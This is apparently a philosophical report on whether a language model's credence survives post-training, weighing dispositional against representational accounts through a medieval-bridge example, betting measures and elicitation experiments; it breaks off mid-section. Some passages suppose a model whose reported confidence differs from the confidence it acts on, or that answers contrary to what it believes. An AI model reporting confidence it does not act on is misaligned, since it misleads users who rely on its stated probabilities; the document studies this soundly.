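# Dispositional and representational criteria for whether an AI model's credence survives post-training

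## What a credence is and what post-training does to a model

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. The term comes from philosophy and probability theory, where it mostly applies to people, but AI researchers now also use it to describe how sure a large language model is of an answer. Developers first train such a model to predict text, then turn it into an assistant through post-training. Post-training changes what the model says and how confident it sounds. It is less clear whether it also changes what the model believes, or whether an earlier credence can survive beneath the new behaviour.

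Whether a model's credence survives post-training depends on what a credence is. On the dispositional criterion, a credence is a pattern of tendencies to act, report and infer, and it persists only as long as that pattern does. On the representational criterion, a credence persists as long as the model still has an internal state that carries the credence's content and strength. A stricter version also requires that state to still function as a belief in the model.

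### Propositions, beliefs and credences

A proposition is what a sentence expresses. The English sentence "Snow is white" and the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) uses "believe" broadly, to mean taking a proposition to be true. People can believe a proposition without thinking about it. Someone who finds plaid ties hideous still finds them hideous while asleep, and philosophers call a belief that lasts in this way a standing belief. This report is about whether a model's standing credences survive post-training.

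People hold some beliefs more firmly than others, and a credence puts a number on the difference: 0 for certainty that the proposition is false, 1 for certainty that it is true, 0.5 for regarding it as equally likely to be either. (A common way to fix the number is by betting: with credence 0.75 that a restaurant is open, 75 cents is the most one should pay for a ticket worth a dollar if it is.)

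A credence is different from a belief about a probability, though the two are easy to confuse. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish believing with credence 0.99 that Paris is in France from believing that there is a 99% chance that Paris is in France. Similarly, a person can be almost certain that a coin's chance of landing heads is one half. Their credence in that claim is close to 1, and the one half is part of what they believe. A model that prints "70%" might be expressing a credence of 0.7 or a belief that the probability is 70%.

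### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the sequence is "The cat sat on the", and "mat", "banana" and "aardvark" each get some probability. To generate text, the software draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and repeats.

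The network turns each token into a list of numbers, which successive layers revise so that it carries more information about the context. These temporary numbers are called activations. The weights are the adjustable numbers that govern the whole computation, and they stay fixed from one conversation to the next. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model's standing representations would lie in the weights and its momentary ones in the activations.

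The last step of the computation, which turns scores into probabilities, matters for any measurement of confidence. The final layer gives every token a score, called a logit. A token with logit x has probability exp(x/T) divided by the sum of that expression over all tokens in the vocabulary, where T is the temperature, a setting the user chooses. A lower temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a higher one spreads it out. For example, if "True" and "False" are the only tokens and have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 at T = 1, the same logits give 0.89 and 0.11 at T = 0.4, with no change to the network.

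Developers make a base model by training a network only to predict the next token. They feed it an enormous amount of text and keep adjusting its weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes the result as a capable text-completion engine that cannot reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation.

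Post-training continues to adjust the base model's weights. Developers usually begin by training the model to predict the replies in a curated set of prompts and replies, which teaches it the format and manners of an assistant. Next, they train it by reward. People rate or rank different answers to the same prompt, the developers train a second network (the reward model) to predict those judgements, and they then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. They usually add an anchor, a penalty that grows as the new model's outputs drift away from those of the model that reward training started with. Without an anchor, the model can start producing odd text that happens to score highly. The finished assistant's probabilities are therefore a compromise between those of the starting model and those that would earn the most reward.

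This procedure can reward qualities other than truth. Hofweber and colleagues list helpfulness, concision and elegance alongside truthfulness. If raters like firm answers, training makes firm answers more probable, even without new evidence on the subject. Post-training often worsens calibration, the match between a model's stated or implied probabilities and how often its answers are right.

### Three ways of measuring a model's confidence

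Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, sort the usual techniques for estimating a model's credence into three groups and illustrate them with the proposition that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. In the first, a researcher asks the model how confident it is and records a credence of 0.75 if it answers "75%". In the second, the researcher asks the model a hundred times who directed the film and counts the answers. Ninety-five answers of "David Fincher" suggest a credence of about 0.95, while forty, with the rest going to Quentin Tarantino and Sofia Coppola, suggest about 0.4. In the third, the researcher presents the statement, asks whether it is true or false, and reads off the probability of the token "True" without sampling an answer.

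All of these have problems. The answer to a direct question is a single random draw, so a model that printed 75% might have printed 80% on another occasion. Sampling many answers reduces this randomness but makes the result depend on the sampling settings, including temperature, as the arithmetic above shows. The result also depends on the rule for drawing tokens. Many systems draw only from the most likely tokens, up to some total probability, and setting that total near zero makes almost any model look consistent. Keeling and Street accept that one can avoid this by setting the temperature to 1 and drawing from the full distribution, which is the one the model learned in training. But they still see no reason to think that the frequencies would then reflect a credence.

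Reading the probability of "True" or "Yes" avoids sampling, but it gives the probability of a string, whereas a credence is about a proposition. The probability of "Yes" after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" seems to be an estimate of how a text continues. Deriving a credence from it requires a bridge principle, and Keeling and Street try several. Equating the credence with the probability of "Yes" leaves out "yes", "sure" and "absolutely". Adding up all the affirmative tokens helps, but some probability always goes to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle", so the totals for yes and no do not sum to 1. Dividing the affirmative total by the combined total for affirmations and denials fixes this, but it ignores "probably" and "unlikely", which also express an attitude to the proposition. There is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". Rewording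 the question also changes the numbers, even though the proposition stays the same.

Hofweber and colleagues nevertheless defend the ratio of affirmations to affirmations plus denials as a definition of credence for language models. They call the idea behind it the Minimal Assent Connection. Put the question "Is it the case that p?" to the model, and let as(p) be the total probability of all replies that assent and ds(p) the total probability of all replies that dissent. Then:

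cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

If a model assigns probability 0.56 to assenting replies, 0.24 to dissenting ones and the remaining 0.20 to evasions and other replies, its credence is 0.56/0.80, or 0.7. The definition deliberately excludes hedged replies. On this account, "I am quite sure that p" combines assent to p with a comment on the speaker's own state, and whether that comment fits the credence is a separate question. This treatment works better for "quite sure" than for "probably", which does not obviously contain an assent to p. The definition also does not address rewording, since it privileges one form of the question.

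Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that their definition covers only what they call revealed belief, and that it fails for a model that has learned to answer contrary to what it believes. This further limit is serious for the question of whether a credence survives post-training, because a measure that consists entirely of the model's answers cannot detect a credence that no longer shapes those answers.

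The gap between strings and propositions may be smaller in practice than in principle. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues found in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that base models, which are trained only on tokens, are remarkably well calibrated about the meaning of their answers to open-ended questions when confidence is measured by sampling. These confidence measurements therefore carry information about propositions, but that doesn't show that a credence produces them. Keeling and Street cite a warning by Stephanie Lin and colleagues that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person.

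### Whether models have credences at all

Decision theorists disagree about what a credence is, even in people. As Keeling and Street describe the dispute, mentalists think credences are real mental states that, together with desires, cause a person's actions, while behaviourists think they are constructs that a theorist derives from a person's choices. Leonard Savage's classic theorem shows that if someone's preferences among gambles obey certain axioms, a theorist can describe that person as maximising expected utility with one particular set of credences. The description can be accurate even if nothing in the person's head corresponds to it.

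Keeling and Street argue that AI researchers who attribute credences to models mean real states of the same kind that people have. If they did not mean this, the researchers would collect consistent choices as evidence and have no reason to expect a credence to give insight into how the model works. This contrast resembles the one between the representational and dispositional criteria, but is not the same. A disposition can be a real feature of a thing, as fragility is of glass, and the dispositions that make up a credence can include tendencies to report and infer as well as to choose.

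Keeling and Street consider it plausible but unproven that models have credences in the mentalist sense. The most promising argument is an inference to the best explanation. A model can navigate a simulated space that it knows only from text, and degrees of confidence about the layout would explain how, but statistical patterns in language might explain it too. Probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train to read a piece of information from a network's activations, provide further evidence because they can tell true statements from false ones better than chance. But desires that happened to correlate with truth would give the same result, and a model could internally mark a statement as true without having a degree of confidence in it.

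Later work has not settled the question. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) conclude that models have robust internal representations of the world, but leave open whether they have beliefs and desires. They consider instability the most serious obstacle, because a small change in a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour. In a survey of the field from the same year, Millière and Buckner still treat the doubts about measuring credences as unresolved.

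*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) provides the most substantial new evidence. Smolin and Wilder gave a range of models 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three domains: chronic kidney disease in patients, hidden roles in the game Werewolf, and the outcomes of social science experiments. Three prompts elicited a probability in some form, and the other thirteen elicited decisions, such as whether to take a bet at given odds. They inferred a single number from some of a model's responses to a case and used it to predict the other responses. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the responses correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the best models, one stated probability recovered over 90% of that predictive performance. Weaker models did much worse, and their decisions shifted when the same problem was framed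 differently.

In a strong model, then, a stated probability is consistent with what the model decides elsewhere, which partly answers the complaint that it is only a random draw. But *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* cites 2025 work by Freedman and Toni, according to which models cannot report credences that satisfy basic axioms of probability. Smolin and Wilder observe that people violate those axioms too, and they treat every response as a noisy reading of an underlying degree of belief. That seems reasonable, since incoherent reports are compatible with an underlying credence, though they make its value harder to determine.

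Smolin and Wilder do not claim to have found belief in the full sense, and they grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and remain a sceptic. Their prompts also require a model that follows instructions, so the results bear on assistants more than on base models. When two of the models reasoned before stating a probability, about half the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which reasoning the model produced. A report of a credence such as 0.7 therefore needs to state the elicitation condition, meaning the prompt, format or task used to elicit it.

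A separate objection is that base models generally lack beliefs, even if they represent the world. A false belief is defective in a way that imagining something false is not. Hofweber and colleagues argue that the only standard for a base model's internal states is whether they help predict the training text, so a false picture of the world that predicts the text well is not defective. Post-training for truthfulness could add the missing standard and so give the model its first beliefs. If this is right, the base model had no credence to lose in post-training.

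Goldstein and Levinstein give grounds for resisting this objection. Representing the world is a good way to predict text about it, so training on text can select states because they track the world. Hofweber and colleagues would answer that truth is then only a means to prediction. But one could say the same of human beliefs. Evolution presumably favoured accurate beliefs because they helped people's ancestors survive, and hardly anyone concludes from this that people have no beliefs. So the objection is reasonable but not decisive.

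Asking whether a credence survives post-training assumes, for the sake of argument, that models, including base models, have credences. Anyone who doubts this can read the question as a conditional: if a model had a credence before post-training, what would it take for the model to still have it afterwards?

### Three models and one statement

Suppose the training text contains patchy evidence that a certain medieval bridge had seven arches. Under a fixed elicitation condition, the base model assigns this statement a probability of 0.7. Its developers then post-train it using raters who prefer firm answers, without adding any new documents about the bridge. Under the same condition and at the same temperature, the post-trained model assigns the statement a probability of 0.89.

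A historian whose credence rises from 0.7 to 0.89 after reading a chronicle has changed their mind and no longer has the old credence. Post-training gives the model no such reason to change. Hofweber and colleagues describe a change of belief through fine-tuning as an external modification rather than a rational response by the model. It is therefore possible that the model still has the 0.7 credence and only its answers have changed, but equally possible that it has lost that credence, whatever the cause, because it no longer acts on it.

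Other developers could train another model from scratch until it matches the post-trained model on every prompt of the kind users send. It would also give the statement a probability of 0.89, take the same bets on the bridge and draw the same conclusions, but it would never have held a credence of 0.7 in the statement during its training.

Intuitions conflict about whether the post-trained model still has the credence of 0.7, and about whether it and the from-scratch model believe the same thing about the bridge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Rudolfo, an alien of unknown constitution who becomes a tax lawyer and football fan and behaves throughout like a person with ordinary beliefs. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, whatever is inside his head, and by the same reasoning the two models believe the same thing. On some theories,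 however, what a state represents depends partly on how it came about, so two states with the same causes and effects today can represent different things because their learning histories differ.

The example specifies the two models' histories and how they respond to ordinary prompts. It leaves open how they would respond to an unusual prompt, such as a page of an old guidebook that breaks off just before the number of arches, and what a probe would find in their activations.

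## Credence as a disposition to act and report

In 1926 the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey proposed that the degree of a belief is roughly "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". The dispositional criterion grew out of this idea, which includes a method for measuring readiness to act numerically.

### Measuring a credence with a bet

A ticket pays a dollar if the medieval bridge had seven arches and nothing otherwise. As with the restaurant ticket, the credence sets the highest price worth paying, which is 70 cents for a credence of 0.7 and 89 cents for a credence of 0.89. At 80 cents, a person with a credence of 0.89 buys the ticket and a person with a credence of 0.7 declines it.

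Money is an imperfect scale for this purpose, because a dollar matters more to some people than to others. Ramsey therefore worked with utility, a measure of how much a person wants an outcome. Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, sets out the resulting formula. If U stands for utility and P(p) for the credence in p, the ticket's utility is an average of its two possible results, weighted by credence:

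U(ticket) = P(p) × U($1) + (1 − P(p)) × U($0)

Solving for the credence gives:

P(p) = (U(ticket) − U($0)) / (U($1) − U($0))

So a person has a credence of 0.7 if the ticket's value to them lies seven tenths of the way from nothing to a dollar. This would be circular if one had to know people's credences before measuring their utilities. Ramsey avoided the circle by starting with a proposition that the person has no stake in and is equally happy to bet on or against. Suppose the person is indifferent between a sure prize and a gamble that pays a better prize if the proposition is true and a worse one if it is false. The sure prize's utility is then halfway between the other two. Repeating this with other prizes fills in the utility scale.

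Elliott argues that Ramsey did not reduce credence to a readiness to bet. Ramsey called the degree of a belief a causal property of the belief, which suggests that the belief helps to produce the person's preferences. If so, measuring credence by bets favours neither criterion, since the credence could be an internal state whose strength affects the bets. The dispositional criterion makes the further claim that a credence consists only of dispositions.

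### From a single bet to a pattern

Robert Stalnaker made that further claim about belief in 1984. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes his definition, on which to believe p is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if p and one's other beliefs were true. Suppose a model-maker wants an accurate replica of the bridge and cuts seven arches. That act would satisfy the desire if the bridge had seven arches, so it counts towards the model-maker's believing that it did. Stalnaker's definition covers outright belief, and Ramsey's measure covers degrees of belief.

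The definition does not require the believer to have any particular internal structure. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that even a simple program that learns by trial and reward could have beliefs in this sense, if it responds to changes in its surroundings in ways that promote its goals. Some readers will therefore want a stricter definition.

In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2002) ties belief to more than behaviour. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will say so if asked and will go to the fridge when they want a beer. These are behavioural dispositions. They will also feel surprise on finding the fridge empty, which is a phenomenal disposition (a disposition to have a certain conscious experience), and will conclude that there is something in the fridge, which is a cognitive disposition (a disposition to enter another mental state).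 Schwitzgebel calls the cluster of dispositions that people associate with a belief its dispositional stereotype. Having the belief means matching the stereotype well enough, and no single disposition is necessary or sufficient.

A middling credence has its own pattern of behavior and reactions. Schwitzgebel observes that as a person's confidence in p falls, they hesitate before asserting p, or refuse to assert it when a mistake would have serious consequences. They are less surprised if p turns out false. Instead of offering a guest a beer, they offer to check whether there is any. For post-training, this means that a credence of 0.7 in the seven arches involves much more than answering "0.7". For example, a bridge with seven arches has six piers between them, so a model with that credence should also put about 0.7 on there having been six piers.

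All these dispositions hold only when other things are equal. Schwitzgebel's character Joe is stingy and doesn't mention the beer in his fridge when a thirsty guest arrives, but he still believes it is there. Similarly, a Muscovite in 1937 may believe Stalin's purges are wrong but condemn them only in private. Schwitzgebel calls such exceptions excused but gives no rule for identifying them, so one has to judge how widespread an exception is and how much it matters. If Joe also walked past the fridge when he was alone and wanted a beer, that would suggest he didn't know the beer was there.

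### Why stop at the surface

Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, calls the general position superficialism about belief, the view that whether someone believes something depends entirely on surface facts. For Schwitzgebel, these include conscious experience and actual and potential behaviour, but not brain states or the low-level organisation of the mind. On this view, a being made of solid balsa wood would have human beliefs if it somehow had all the right dispositions.

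Schwitzgebel's intuitive argument uses cases in which a creature has the dispositions typical of an attitude without the familiar internal workings, or the reverse. In one case, which resembles the story of Rudolfo, the alien tax lawyer, a creature with utterly unfamiliar internal workings recoils from plaid dungarees and thinks less of anyone who wears them. Most people would say that it finds them hideous. *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) describes the opposite case. A brain scanner finds a sentence stored in Andi's head that means that giraffes are born six feet tall. But Andi guesses three feet when asked, assumes that any giraffe as tall as a man is older, and is astonished when a zookeeper tells her the truth. It seems wrong to say that she believed all along that giraffes are born six feet tall.

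Andi's case is a good objection to the presence version of the representational criterion, on which the stored sentence would be enough. It is not an objection to the role version, which also requires the sentence to function as a belief. Schwitzgebel anticipates this defence and proposes looking for the greatest gap between structure and dispositions that any such account still allows, expecting dispositions to be the better guide to belief there too. This prediction concerns cases nobody has described yet, so it carries less weight than Andi's case. Her case is also unusually clear-cut, since post-training rarely removes every trace of an earlier pattern.

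The pragmatic argument starts from the premise that we care what others believe because we want to know what they will do, feel and conclude. Schwitzgebel imagines that we kept "belief" for people with a standard interior and used "schmelief" for people with the same dispositions but a different interior. We would soon want a word for what the two groups share, and that word would be the useful one, since we rarely know anything about a new acquaintance's interior.

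The argument is somewhat weaker for language models. Developers can inspect and modify a model's internals, and they may want to know what the model would do after another round of training. That is still an interest in what the model would do, though a less direct one, and Schwitzgebel grants that architecture matters where it supports the dispositions people care about. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum raise a different objection, that a scientific account of belief has to describe the underlying mechanisms.

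### When only the reports change

Suppose post-training had changed only what the model reports about the bridge. It now confidently reports a probability of 0.89 that the bridge has seven arches. But when it manages a small budget and can buy the ticket, it will still pay no more than 70 cents, and when it estimates how much stone the builders needed, it still assigns a probability of 0.7 to six piers.

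Schwitzgebel calls this in-between belief, in which a subject neither quite has a belief nor quite lacks it. The 2002 paper illustrates it with human examples. Ellen, who studied Spanish at school, agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, yet correctly uses "anarquista" as a masculine noun when speaking of a man. Geraldine sincerely denies that her teenage son smokes marijuana, but when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, she is afraid and suspicious, and she sees through his denials.

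In-between belief is different from middling confidence. In some situations Geraldine is confident that her son smokes, and in others she is confident that he doesn't, so she does not have a credence of 0.6. Similarly, the average of the model's 0.7 and 0.89, about 0.8, is not its credence. A model with a credence of 0.8 would report 0.8 and pay up to 80 cents for the ticket, whereas this model reports 0.89 and will not pay 71 cents.

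By the dispositional criterion, then, the old credence partly persists. Whether to emphasize the model's reports or its actions depends on the purpose of the description. Someone who relies on the model's answers should treat its credence as 0.89, while an owner who lets it spend money should plan for 0.7. The most useful description differs between these cases even though the model's state is the same.

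Schwitzgebel sometimes gives choices more weight than reports. The 2012 paper describes Juliet, a white professor who sincerely says that people of all races are equally beautiful, but whose spontaneous reactions favour white people. Schwitzgebel rejects the view that her sincere endorsement settles what she believes, partly because that view flatters the believer, and thinks that a person's lived choices usually matter more to the people around them. By that standard, the 0.7 is the better candidate for the model's credence. But some assistants mostly answer questions, so their reports are also lived choices.

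"Partly persists" is a vague verdict that won't satisfy someone who wants a yes or a no. But Schwitzgebel holds that once all of Geraldine's dispositions are known, there is no further fact about what she really believes. On this view, the informative result for the model is a list of which dispositions changed and which did not. A probe that found a value of 0.7 inside the network would not settle whether the credence persisted.

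### Beliefs and desires together

Roderick Chisholm raised the classic objection to dispositional accounts in 1957. Suppose Geronimo believes that his aunt will arrive at the railway terminal in twenty-five minutes. He is disposed to go there only if he wants to pick her up and has roughly the right idea of how to get there. A belief leads to behaviour only in combination with desires and other beliefs, so a list of behaviours cannot define it.

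A post-trained model could report "0.89" with either of two different credences. It may have a credence of 0.89 and aim to report it accurately, or it may have a credence of 0.7 and a preference for firm answers, which its raters rewarded.

Schwitzgebel accepts Chisholm's point but denies that it undermines his own account. The point defeats attempts to translate all talk of the mind into talk of behaviour, whereas an account that only says when a person has a given belief can freely mention the person's desires. Philosophers who still want the translation can use a method that David Lewis developed from an idea of Ramsey's. They write down everything that ordinary psychology holds about how beliefs, desires, perceptions and actions affect one another, and then replace each mental term with a variable. A person has the beliefs and desires in question if some set of the person's states fits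 the whole pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this may avoid Chisholm's objection.

Both replies preserve the definition, but neither gives an observer a way to determine which pairing of credence and desire a particular model has. Interpretationism, a view related to dispositionalism, is more helpful here. Interpretationists hold that to have a belief is to behave in a way that is best explained by attributing that belief. In Daniel Dennett's version, the observer treats a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and checks whether this predicts its behaviour well. Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language and has to work out the speaker's meanings, beliefs and desires all at once. Both accept that two interpretations may sometimes be equally good, in which case there is no fact about which is right.

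Lewis proposed principles for choosing between interpretations, and Elliott explains how they fit together. Rationalisation comes first and selects the assignment of credences and desires that makes the most sense of the subject's choices, including those they would make after learning new things. Charity then breaks ties by favouring credences that are reasonable given the subject's history of evidence.

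Under this ordering, if both pairings explain everything the post-trained model does in the bridge case, the interpreter uses charity to choose between them. Post-training supplied no new documents about the bridge, so the more reasonable credence is the old one, and the interpreter should conclude that the model still has a credence of 0.7 and has acquired a preference for firm answers. A dispositionalist who looks only at present tendencies has no such tie-breaker. If the two pairings predict different choices, however, the interpreter should go by what the model chooses. If it buys the ticket for 80 cents in a setting where a firm tone earns it nothing, the purchase counts in favour of 0.89, regardless of what evidence the model has received.

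### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder's experiment comes close to this test because most of its decision prompts tell the model what to care about. They asked for thirteen decisions in each case, twelve of which belonged to matched sets of three. In the kidney disease cases, one prompt in a set told the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. Another offered a bet that gained four points if the patient had the disease and lost one if not. The third told the model to treat a missed case as four times as bad as a needless screening.

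For a model that follows its instructions, the bet and the cost prompt present the same decision. With credence c, the bet's expected gain is 4c − (1 − c), or 5c − 1, which is positive when c is above 20%. The cost prompt gives the same cut-off. Other sets had cut-offs of 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

To connect the answers, Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind everything a model does in a given case. The model's numerical report should equal z on average. For each decision, the chance of acting should rise with z according to:

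log-odds(act) = α + β × log-odds(z), with β greater than 0

where the log-odds of a probability x are log(x / (1 − x)). They estimated α and β for each prompt from one group of cases. In new cases they inferred z from the model's probability reports alone and predicted its decisions, then did the reverse.

This procedure produced the high predictive accuracy for capable models described in the previous section. Further checks made curve-fitting a less likely explanation for the result. Smolin and Wilder estimated the curves from two kinds of prompt and predicted decisions on the remaining kind, then did the same across domains, estimating in two and predicting in the third. The best models remained highly predictable, with z accounting for roughly 60 to 80% of the variation, while the weaker models became much less predictable. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one brought no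 detectable improvement.

That last result bears on in-between belief. If a model's reports and choices diverged from case to case, a second number should have helped, but it did not across the nine models and three domains. Such divergence therefore does not seem to be common in finished assistants, at least on questions like these.

This check would not detect a uniform exaggeration, though, because α and β can compensate for it. Suppose a model reports 0.3 whenever it is prepared to act as if the probability were 0.2. Its reports would still predict its decisions perfectly. The exaggeration would appear only in the cut-offs. If told to act when the probability is at least 20%, the model would start acting at a reported probability of 30%. Smolin and Wilder also estimated these cut-offs. Of the three models they plotted, the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, had cut-offs closer to the instructed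 values than Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B did. Weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision, which Smolin and Wilder note could be explained by risk aversion.

The best models' reports roughly match their choices, and a dispositionalist would want such a match before attributing any credence to them. The evidence covers only low probabilities, since no matched set had a cut-off above a third, so it would not reveal a gap between reporting 0.89 and betting at 0.7. The prompts also told the models to reason before answering, so a model might write down an estimate and then apply the stated rule to it. This doesn't matter on the dispositional criterion, because a person who works out the odds on paper before betting still has the disposition to bet that way.

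Smolin and Wilder did not compare models before and after post-training, but a researcher could use their method to do so by running the sixteen prompts on both versions of a model and checking whether the reports, bets and other decisions all moved by the same amount. On a dispositional account, the old credence would be gone if they did, and would partly persist if only the reports moved. The earlier version would be hard to test, because a base model cannot reliably follow such prompts.

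### A believer without preferences

There may be a deeper reason why bets are a poor test for a base model. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek (2007) imagined a Zen monk who is confident that the mountain across the valley is Everest and not K2, but who is indifferent among all things. He would not care whether he won a bet that it is Everest. U($1) and U($0) are therefore equal for him, and Ramsey's formula gives his credence as zero divided by zero. They conclude that if such a monk is conceivable, no account can define credences in terms of preferences.

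A base model resembles the monk in some ways. It assigns probabilities to continuations, but it is not obvious that it wants anything. If a credence were just a readiness to bet, a model that wants nothing would have no credence of 0.7 for post-training to remove.

Elliott replies by considering the preferences the monk would have if his desires were different. In Elliott's example, two monks, Zee and Zed, have different credences and no desires. They make the same choices now and would continue to do so whatever they learned, so we cannot use Lewis's principle of rationalisation to distinguish their credences. But if both wanted money and their credences stayed the same, they would pay different prices for the same ticket. Elliott argues that if preferences work roughly as expected utility theory describes, any two distinct sets of credences would produce different preferences under some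 set of desires. A credence can then consist in what it would contribute to preferences under other desires, even if it contributes nothing to the agent's actual preferences.

Elliott illustrates the idea with a robot that has one compartment for beliefs and another for desires. An engineer can hold the belief compartment fixed, run through every setting of the desire compartment, and record the resulting choices. Language models have no such compartments. Post-training is the usual way to give a model something like desires, and it adjusts the same weights that produced the 0.7. We cannot assume that post-training leaves the credence unchanged, because that is the question. Describing a bettor in the prompt and letting the base model continue the story avoids changing the weights, but the bets may reveal the character's credence instead of the model's.

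Elliott's reply also creates a problem for superficialists. The engineer has to know what counts as leaving the robot's beliefs unchanged, and that is a fact about the robot's internal workings. Preferences still measure credence, but credence is now an internal state, which is close to the role version of the representational criterion.

Schwitzgebel's longer list of dispositions offers a simpler solution. The monk would be surprised if a guide told him that he was looking at K2, and he would infer that he was in the Himalayas. Schwitzgebel makes the same reply about the philosopher Galen Strawson's "weather watchers", creatures that have opinions about the weather but cannot act on them. They still have the experiences and draw the inferences that go with those opinions. For a base model, it is safer to appeal to the inferences, since few people would rely on the model being surprised.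 If the probability it gives to six piers rises and falls with the probability it gives to seven arches across many texts, it has part of the pattern of dispositions without wanting anything.

### Which dispositions count for a system that only writes

Whether a credence survives post-training depends on which dispositions count, and philosophers disagree about that. Schwitzgebel's 2012 paper contrasts behaviourist lists, which contain only outward behaviour, with intellectualist lists, which contain only what the subject would endorse, and argues for a liberal list that includes both, along with inner experience and inference. If an assistant's reports change but its bets do not, the old credence is gone on an intellectualist list but largely survives on a behaviourist list that gives most weight to choices.

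A strict behaviourist might require bodily action in a shared world, in which case a system that only produces text could never believe anything, before or after training. But many assistants now do more than produce text. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss software agents, each built around a language model, that lived in a simulated town. One of them had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, so it invited the other residents and asked what activities they would like. None of this involved bodily movement, but it is hard to make sense of those conversations without attributing a plan and some beliefs to the agent. If an agent can spend money or run programs, a dispositionalist can compare its choices with its reports.

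Experience is the harder item. On Schwitzgebel's own view, a system with no conscious experience is at best an in-between believer, however well it behaves. Schwitzgebel expects that experts will disagree for a long time about which AI systems are conscious, and that people will want to talk about what such systems believe in the meantime. The 2025 paper therefore introduces belief*, pronounced "belief-star", which requires the behavioural and cognitive dispositions and leaves out the experiences. A language model has the belief* that p if:

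- it consistently gives p, or something to the same effect, when someone asks it directly;
- it often brings up p where p is relevant to something else it is writing;
- it rarely denies p, claims not to know, or denies what plainly follows from p;
- it commonly draws the obvious conclusions from p and its other beliefs* when they matter to its text;
- these tendencies are fairly stable unless it receives evidence against p.

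In March 2025 Schwitzgebel judged that language models did not generally meet these conditions, though they came close for common knowledge such as the capital of France. When asked which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet first answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that it was cobalt. The capable models that Smolin and Wilder tested in 2026 were much more consistent in the decisions studied, so belief* now probably extends well beyond common knowledge.

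It makes more sense to apply the stability condition to a model with fixed weights than across post-training. The test is then whether the model's tendencies hold from one conversation to the next. The base model can pass it for 0.7, and the post-trained model can pass it for 0.89. Post-training caused this shift without any new evidence about the bridge, but that need not mean the 0.7 was unstable and so never a belief* of any strength. A blow to the head can also change what a person thinks, and nobody takes this as proof that they had no opinion beforehand.

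Belief* is the most practical list of dispositions for judging whether a credence survives post-training, because it lets one compare two versions of a model without first deciding whether either is conscious. If consciousness turns out to be necessary for belief, the comparison will still show how the behavioural and cognitive parts of the pattern changed.

### The verdict on the bridge

Suppose post-training changed the whole pattern, so that the model now reports 0.89 for the seven arches, pays up to 89 cents for the ticket and puts 0.89 on the six piers. On the dispositional criterion, it no longer has a credence of 0.7. This is true even though the model received no reason to change its mind, because the criterion concerns what the model tends to do, not whether it acquired those tendencies rationally. If later training restored the old pattern, the model would have a credence of 0.7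 again, but it would not have had one in the meantime.

On the dispositional view, the model that other developers trained from scratch believes the same thing about the bridge as the post-trained one if their dispositions match. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits such as extraversion, which two people have to the same degree if their dispositions are exactly the same, however much their brains differ. History can matter only where a disposition itself refers to the past, such as a tendency to recognise the same stuff one drank as a child. Both models know the bridge only through text, so this exception gives little reason to think their beliefs differ.

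However, the match has to hold in all relevant circumstances, and the example guarantees it only for the kinds of prompts users send. The post-trained model might give "seven" a probability of 0.7 when continuing the unfinished page of the old guidebook, while the model trained from scratch gives it 0.89. The two models would then differ in at least one disposition, and a dispositionalist would have to decide whether that difference is a minor exception or a sign that the old pattern is still present and something in ordinary conversation keeps it from showing.

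## Dispositions that are present but blocked

A wine glass in a padded box is still fragile, although dropping the box would not break it. If a credence is a disposition, the post-trained model might likewise still have its credence of 0.7 in the seven arches while something stops that credence from showing in its answers. Philosophers call such a blocker a mask. A dispositionalist who accepts masks can agree that a credence sometimes survives without being expressed, and need not adopt the representational criterion to do so. The difficulty is that post-training changes the model itself, so the mask would have to be part of the model, whereas the padding is separate from the glass.

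### Why "would break if struck" fails

Under the simple conditional analysis, a thing has a disposition to give response r to stimulus s if and only if it would give r if s occurred. For example, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) counts Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine among the analysis's supporters. If this analysis were right, there could be no masked credences, because a model that would not report 0.7 or bet at 0.7 when tested would have no disposition to do so.

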